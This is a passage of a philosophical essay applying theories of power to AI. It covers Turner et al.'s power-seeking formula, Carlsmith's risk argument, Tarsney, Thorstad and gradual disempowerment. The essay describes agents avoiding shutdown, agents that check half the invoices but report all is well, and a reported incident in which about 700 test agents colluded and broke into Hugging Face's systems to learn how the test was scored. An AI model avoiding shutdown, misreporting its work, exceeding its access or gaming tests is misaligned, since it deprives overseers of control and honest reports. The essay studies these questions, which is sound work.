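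In all these results, the language models may only be copying people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment with two invented currencies, in which models learned that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. The people may have chosen Tenits only because they were offered more of them. The models still strongly preferred options in Tenits, almost as much as when people really did prefer one currency, though the effect weakened as copying became more expensive.

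A preference can be real even if it was copied. A child who supports her father's football team really wants it to win. But she still wants this after meeting supporters of another team, whereas a model that favours Tenits only because of the last example it read would presumably favour Tanas after reading a different one. The currency experiment is therefore better evidence that the model copied a particular choice than that models can't have preferences.

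Models' descriptions of their own goals can't settle the matter either. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their goals with the decisions they made in four medical tasks. Suppose that missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. At a 10 per cent chance of disease, the expected harm is the same whether or not a doctor diagnoses it (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), so a doctor who must decide should diagnose the disease whenever the chance is higher than that. The researchers worked backwards from the probabilities a model gave and the diagnoses it made to infer how much weight its decisions seemed to give each error. They also allowed the model to defer the decision for a penalty.

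The models' decisions were substantially consistent, but all of the models described poorly the costs that best explained those decisions. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the ex post welcome test by asking a model afterwards whether it got what it wanted. On a functional view, the evidence supports crediting some models with steady preferences about some things, such as which question to answer, but not crediting any model with a preference about whatever its answers happen to affect.

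### A recommender that changes people's minds

Abizadeh does not discuss AI systems, so applying his test to one is an inference. Suppose a firm trains a system to recommend videos that hold people's attention. Videos attacking a planned wind farm hold attention well, so the system recommends them often, and many users turn against the wind farm. Who, if anyone, had power over this change of opinion?

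The system caused the change in opinion, but that is only entity power. To test whether it favoured the change, engineers could have it choose between two videos. One keeps a user watching for 10 minutes and doesn't change his opinions. The other keeps him watching for 9 minutes but makes him angry about the wind farm, which leads him to watch for 2 extra minutes the next day.

If the firm trained the system to maximise today's viewing, it will choose the calm video, because 10 is more than 9. Any change of opinion it causes is a by-product. If the firm trained it to maximise viewing over both days, it will choose the angry video, because 9 + 2 is more than 10. It would switch to the calm one if anger stopped bringing people back. Its choice therefore depends on the change of opinion, and someone who follows Dennett could reasonably say that it favours the change as a means to more viewing.

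On List's stricter view, whether the system favours the change in users' opinions depends on what it represents internally. If it has learned only that certain videos lead to more viewing the next day, and doesn't represent anyone's opinion, it favours more viewing but not the change in opinion that produces it. If it does represent opinions and uses them to choose videos, it favours the change. It then also has power over what users think, provided that it could win them over to the wind farm if that served its goal better. If favouring requires consciousness, the system favours nothing and has no agent power.

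The firm is a better candidate, but its wish for viewers doesn't alone determine what it favours. If the directors learn why people keep coming back, are delighted, and leave the system running for that reason, the firm favours the change of opinion and exercises power in continuing it. If they are horrified and switch the system off, the earlier change was unwelcome.

The difficult case is a firm that never learns that its system has changed people's opinions. If the firm wants viewers however it gets them, we can argue that the change is welcome to it, as the police officer's death was to the godfather. Its wish for viewers also explains why it built the system, so on Abizadeh's account it may have exercised power over opinions without knowing that it had changed any. If the firm also aims to stay out of politics, this argument fails, because its directors would not have been glad to learn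 of the change.

A firm may also dislike how the system changes people's opinions but keep it running for the profits. On the broad reading of favouring one's own efficacy, the firm exercises power in changing those opinions. On the narrower reading, it has the power to stop the change but chooses not to use it, like the factory owner who pollutes the river.

What the firm could achieve if it tried is a separate question. If its engineers can make users like or dislike the wind farm, the firm has power over opinion in both directions, even if it has never thought of using it. If they can't predict which way a new version will push people, the firm can end the system's influence but can't choose its direction. In that case, asking the firm to switch the system off could help a campaigner for the wind farm, but asking it to win people round would not.

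Finally, nobody may have favoured the change. The system may have maximised only today's viewing, and the directors may have been unaware of the change and disliked it when they found out. In that case nobody wielded power in turning users against the wind farm, though the firm could still have had the power to prevent it. List warns of responsibility gaps, in which an AI system does harm and nobody seems to bear enough responsibility to match it. He is willing to consider holding some AI systems themselves responsible. In this example, asking why the firm never checked would be more useful.

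### Agents that know what their owner wants

Suppose a restaurant owner has AI agents that order his supplies, answer complaints and deal with his landlord. One night his fish supplier raises its prices. Based on his tastes and budget, the agents move the order to another supplier while he is asleep. In the morning he is pleased, though he never asked them to switch.

The owner resembles the godfather whose henchmen act before he has said a word. No source draws this comparison, but Abizadeh's account seems to imply that the owner has the power over the order if the agents would have stayed with the old supplier had he preferred that. We can conclude this without deciding whether the agents have preferences. The henchmen do have preferences, and the officer's death still shows the godfather's power because it depended on what he wanted.

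It makes little difference that the owner once set up the agents, just as it makes little difference that a godfather once earned his reputation. But if the owner checked the orders every night and was ready to cancel any he disliked, he would be standing by, like the farmer with her rainmaking machine, and his power would be agential.

The agents have power of their own only if they can favour things and get them when the owner wants something else. Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. Suppose the owner wants every invoice checked, but his agents check half and report that all is well. They have some power over how many invoices get checked if we credit them with a preference for less tedious work. Otherwise, the owner just has less power than he thought.

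His power also depends on whether the agents can adopt his priorities. The models Yamin and colleagues tested struggled to apply the costs users gave them. If the owner considers running out of fish five times as bad as throwing some away, agents with the same weakness may order as though the two were equally bad. He would then have power over which supplier he uses but little over how often he runs out.

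The company that makes the agents may also have power over the owner's orders. Suppose it could update them overnight, without his noticing, to favour a wholesaler it owns. By the ex ante test, it could then obtain his custom whenever it wanted to, even if it never did. His position would be like the godfather's if someone else could change the henchmen's loyalties while he slept. Before offering the owner a discount, the fish supplier who lost the order would do well to find out whether the company had made such an update.

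## What it means to seek power

The company that makes the restaurant owner's agents can redirect his orders with an overnight update. It may have planned this from the start, or its engineers may only have wanted a quick way to fix faults. Its power over his orders is the same either way, but it sought that power only in the first case. Abizadeh explains what it means to have and exercise power but doesn't define seeking it, so applying his tests to seeking power is an inference.

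### Gaining power and aiming at it

Suppose a chain of bakeries buys its only rival. The chain is now the region's only large buyer of flour, so it can more or less dictate the price to local millers.

The directors may have wanted only the rival's ovens and never thought about the millers. Or they may have noticed the effect on the flour price and been pleased, though they would have bought the rival for its ovens anyway. They may have bought the rival to control the price, because cheap flour would raise profits. Or they may enjoy having the millers at their mercy, and would want this even if it earned them nothing.

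| Control of the flour price is... | Are the directors glad of it? | Did they buy the rival to get it? | Would they want it if it earned nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A by-product | No | No | No |
| A welcome by-product | Yes | No | No |
| A means to profit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wanted for itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We can tell these cases apart by asking what the directors would have done in other circumstances. If the chain had already controlled the flour price, it would still have had a reason to buy the ovens, but no reason to buy the rival for the sake of control. If control stopped being profitable, directors who wanted it as a means would give it up, while directors who enjoyed it would pay to keep it.

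The directors pass the linkage test only if they bought the rival partly because they favoured control of the flour price. Directors who never thought about the millers did not favour this outcome, so they already fail the welcome test. Directors who bought the rival to gain control pass both tests, whether they wanted control for profit or for its own sake. The linkage test doesn't distinguish these motives, because it depends on whether a preference helps explain the purchase, not on why the directors had that preference.

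Directors who were merely pleased are harder to classify. Suppose they welcomed cheap flour because it raised profits, and wanted the ovens for the same reason. Their general preference for profit then explains both the purchase and their pleasure at its side effect. By Abizadeh's reasoning about the film mogul, they exercised power in gaining control of the flour price. But it would be odd to say they sought control, since they would have made the same purchase if it had brought them none. Seeking something involves being ready to adjust what you do to get it. So people can exercise power in gaining more power without having sought it.

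A competition regulator might block the purchase whatever the motive, since the millers are equally exposed. The motive matters more for predicting what the chain will do next. If the millers found a new buyer abroad, a chain that wanted only ovens would do nothing, but one that wanted control might try to buy the shipping company.

The same distinctions apply to an AI agent, at least if we credit it with steady preferences. Suppose a publisher's agent asks for one file from the archive to compile a sales report. The administrator can't grant access to a single file, so he grants access to the whole archive. The wider access is a by-product, even if the agent would prefer to have it. But if the agent could have had the file alone and asked for the whole archive because it expected to need other files later, it sought access as a means. If it keeps requesting access to systems that none of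 its tasks involve, it may want access for itself.

The administrator could offer the file on its own and see whether the agent still asks for the archive. He should also worry about access the agent never sought, because under the ex ante test the agent's power doesn't depend on how it got into the archive.

An agent can also come to want something for its own sake that it used to want only as a means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys are useful only for what they can open, so the system was gathering an ability that it didn't use. Thorstad thinks a capable language model is much less likely to make this mistake, because it can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. But a miser can explain why hoarding money is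 pointless and still hoard it.

Arguments about dangerous AI usually treat power as a means to an end. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that sufficiently capable agents that make plans will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because it helps them pursue their objectives. He contrasts such agents with nuclear contamination, which may be very hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An agent that seeks power may work to defeat whoever tries to stop it, as the bakery chain might when the millers find another buyer. He argues that the danger comes from agents that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend, because of problems with the agents' objectives. In 2021 he put the chance that this would lead to existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and the following year he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

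### Turner's formula

If power helps with almost any objective, we should be able to measure it without knowing which objective an agent has. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measures power this way by averaging over many possible objectives.

In their model, an agent moves between states, which might be positions in a game. Its action in each state determines which state comes next, perhaps with an element of chance. A reward function R gives every state a number, which represents how good it is to be there for an agent with a certain goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V\*(s), the optimal value of a state s, is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in s can expect if it acts as well as possible. The agent's power in s is:

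Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over all the reward functions we are considering. We subtract R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent is about to enter an end state, where it will stay for ever. If the reward there is r and γ is 0.9, its discounted future rewards add up to 0.9r + 0.81r + ... = 9r. Multiplying this by the fraction, which is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, gives r. The agent's power is therefore the average reward of the best end state it can reach.

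Now let the reward of each end state be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each reward independent of the others. If the agent can reach only one end state, its power is 1/2. If it can reach n of them, the chance that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the average of the highest is:

1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

This gives 2/3 for two end states and 3/4 for three. More options mean more power, but each new option adds less than the one before.

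Like the ex ante welcome test, this formula varies what the agent wants while keeping its situation the same. But an agent that can reach only one end state still scores 1/2, even though it has no say in what happens to it. Barry would call this 1/2 luck, because the agent can expect to get it without having a choice. Subtracting it leaves 0 for one end state, 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 for two and 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for three. Under the two-way welcome test, too, an agent has no power when only one outcome is possible.

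Whether an agent can choose between two end states or three, the probabilistic measure D is 1 for each state, since the agent will enter a state if it favours doing so and stay out if it doesn't. Unlike D, the formula of Turner and colleagues accounts for the value of having a third option. But it doesn't identify which outcomes the agent has power over, which is usually what people who have to deal with the agent want to know.

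The formula assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, which can give strange results. Turner and colleagues note that some choice of lottery ticket would win you the jackpot, but you don't have the power to win it. They therefore offer a second version, which replaces the best course of action with the best one the agent knows about. Suppose an agent could reach five end states but knows how to reach only three. Its power on this version is 3/4, and rises to 5/6 when it learns how to reach the other two. Dahl's father similarly gained power over his son's Saturdays by noticing how the boy responded to him.

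### Seeking power without wanting it

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. This definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants or why it acts. A bakery chain that bought its rival only for its ovens would count as seeking power if the purchase left the chain better placed to pursue a wide range of goals.

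Still, the definition lets Turner and colleagues prove a result about which actions are best for most goals. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to a single end state, or stay on and choose between two others. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these end states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and one of the other states gets it in four, so staying on is best for two thirds of these goals. They generalise this to larger environments. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid shutdown if it can reach many other states by staying on.

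This isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move has a two in three chance of being the best one. For most goals in this example, seeking more power would be a detour, just as someone who knows she wants to go to Leeds has no reason to travel through a station with trains to everywhere.

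The model also can't represent power that works through people anticipating one another's wishes, because the next state in the model depends on the current state and the agent's action, never on the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this kind of power, but the limitation follows from their set-up.

The godfather can neither speak nor move after a stroke, but his men read his face and do whatever he favours. If the only question is whether a police officer lives or dies, the model has to give the officer some fixed chance of dying, say 50 per cent, because the godfather can't act. With independent and uniform rewards as before, the godfather's power is then 1/2, the same as if he had no influence. But he always gets the outcome he prefers, so his power should be 2/3, the same as that of someone who can choose between two end states.

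Fixing this by including his facial expression in the description of the state would require us to suppose that he wanted the officer alive while his face showed that he wanted him dead, because the formula varies his goal while keeping the state the same. Pretending that wanting is an action would give the right number, but only by treating elicitory power as agential. The formula would also leave out the influence of an AI system whose users had learned to guess what it would recommend and acted on it without asking, however much their decisions varied with the system's preferences.

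### Predicting what an agent will do

The figures of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 depend on the goals we average over. If we were certain that an agent valued only being shut down, shutdown would be the state with the most power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about a rational agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. He assumes only that we have no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any set of preferences in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

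In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. This roughly explains why survival is useful for so many goals, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed. But real choices seldom work like this, because taking one option usually means giving up another.

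Tarsney proves that we cannot use any complete ranking of positions by power to predict, for every pair of positions, which one such an agent is more likely to choose. To adapt his example, suppose a travel company will assign a customer to one of four hotels at random, but first lets her choose one of two vouchers. The first lets her rule out one hotel, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. The second triples one hotel's weight in the draw, giving it a chance of 3/6 = 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

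| | First voucher | Second voucher |
|---|---|---|
| She dreads one hotel and likes the other three equally: chance of a hotel she likes | 1 | 5/6 |
| She loves one hotel and dislikes the other three equally: chance of the one she loves | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A customer who is easy to please should take the first voucher, and one who is hard to please should take the second. We can't say which voucher a customer is more likely to choose unless we know something about what customers tend to want.

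D doesn't help us choose between the vouchers either. With the first, a customer has a 1/3 chance of getting a given hotel if she wants it and no chance if she wants to avoid it. With the second, she has a 1/2 chance if she wants it and a 1/6 chance if she uses the voucher on another hotel. D is 1/3 for both vouchers, although both customers have good reason to prefer one to the other. This suggests that we should often ask what someone has the power to obtain or prevent, rather than how much power she has overall.

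A customer who could choose any hotel would be better off than with either voucher, whatever her preferences. Tarsney therefore thinks that predictions of power-seeking are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. These predictions are much less informative if future AI systems have to compete in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking power brings serious risks.

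Thorstad objects that even if we knew which positions are useful, we might not be able to predict what agents will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To argue that AI systems are likely to cause a catastrophe, we would have to show that they care so little about the effects on people that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

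He argues that power as Turner and colleagues define it doesn't help with this, because seeking it is compatible with benevolent aims. An agent that wants to save the whales will also try to put itself in a good position to do so. This is true, and Turner and colleagues can accept it. They wanted to find out whether power is useful for many different goals, and building hostility into the definition would have prejudged the answer. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

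A defender can add that people can lose power even to a system with benevolent aims. Suppose a city's AI system takes control of every road and traffic signal to save lives. Ambulances arrive sooner, and residents are grateful. But if residents came to prefer quieter but somewhat less safe streets, they wouldn't get them, because the system has taken that decision away for their own good. Thorstad could reply that a better system would also value their having a say. It might, but whether it does depends on what it has learned to care about. That is his point, and we can't find out what a system cares about by counting goals.

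He has two further arguments against relying on such counts. The first replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has eight states and the agent could otherwise choose between two end states. With independent rewards, the best of the ten states is in Dreamland 80 per cent of the time, so going there is now the best choice for most goals. If agents would therefore tend to go there, we can make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because any sensible agent would treat eight ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would choose.

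This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the number of states alone. To answer it, we have to know which differences between states matter to the goals that real systems are likely to have. Unlike extra sheep, money and computing power are useful for many of those goals, but we know this from experience of what people and machines try to do.

Thorstad also argues that an agent's goals don't come from shuffling rewards. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Nor does he become more likely to commit a crime as we think of more crimes he could commit. Similarly, an AI system acquires its goals through training, which may make some goals far more likely than others.

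This objection is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, because that argument rests on the difficulty of training a system to have the right objectives. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong objective isn't enough. For example, a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be unlikely to overthrow humanity as a result. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This answer is weak evidence of what a system would do, for the same reason that naming a painting to save from an imaginary fire is weak evidence of what a system prefers. Agents' behaviour when they have a task and an opportunity is better evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions.

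### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

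If we credit the agents with preferences, they seem to have sought power as a means. They wanted information about the scoring, presumably because it would help them do well in the test, and access to the company's systems was a way to get it. Their wanting the access would then help explain why they broke in, so under the linkage test they exercised power in gaining it. Nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that they wanted access for its own sake.

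To check this, we would have to know what the agents would have done if someone had explained the scoring to them at the start. The access was only a means if they would then have left Hugging Face alone. If they would have broken in anyway, METR's explanation is incomplete. It would also help to know whether they kept looking for access after learning what they needed. We shouldn't rely only on the reasons the agents wrote down, since language models can misdescribe their own priorities.

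The motive for such an attack is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. The ex ante test measures what the agents could have obtained from inside the company's systems if they had come to favour it, however trivial their reason for breaking in.

Both sides of the debate can use this incident. Carlsmith can say that agents with a narrow and fairly ordinary goal sought power nobody had given them, because it was useful. Thorstad can say that wanting to understand a scoring system is very far from wanting to disempower humanity, and that around 500 agents didn't take part. But the incident counts against assuming that systems that give good moral answers in conversation will respect other people's property when trying to finish a task.

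### Losing power when nobody seeks it

Carlsmith's argument ends with the disempowerment of humanity. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The power that Turner and colleagues measure matches none of these notions. If a person could once reach three end states and can now reach only two, her power by their measure falls from 3/4 to 2/3, but she may hardly notice.

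One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want the same toppings but would go along with any suggestion. Each has complete power over the pizza. But once they want different toppings and stop deferring to one another, one friend can be sure of getting the toppings he wants only if the others can't stop him. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense tends to disempower others.

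People can also lose power that nobody was trying to take. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize control.

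Suppose a town council gets most of its money from residents' income tax. If residents want a library, there is an 80 per cent chance that the council will build one, because it fears they will move away. If they don't want one, the chance is 10 per cent. D is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Years later, nearly all the town's revenue comes from automated warehouses, and the council loses little money if residents leave. The chance of a library is now 45 per cent if they want one and 35 per cent if they don't, since councillors still have to win elections. D has fallen to 0.1.

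The residents' power may have passed to someone else. If the council now does whatever the warehouses' owner would like, for fear that he will move them, he has gained elicitory power, perhaps without wanting it. But if the council follows a formula that maximises revenue, the outcome may not depend on anyone's wishes. Residents might recover some power in the first case by making it harder for the owner to leave, but this would not help in the second.

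Residents of a rich town may not even realise what they have lost. The town can afford a library and a swimming pool, and if they like both, these outcomes pass the ex post welcome test. The residents are then in the same position as people whose water supply would keep providing water even if they came to want something else.

One objection is that residents can still vote. If they all came to favour a different council, they would get one, so as a group they have kept a great deal of power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also have to show that this collective power will weaken. They argue that economic, political and cultural influence reinforce one another, so that wealth people no longer help to produce could be used to shape laws and opinions. How far this will go is uncertain and depends partly on what voters do while their votes still count. To find out how much power they have left,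 residents could look at what the council does when they want one thing and the town's revenue depends on another. Liking what the council builds doesn't show that they have power over it.
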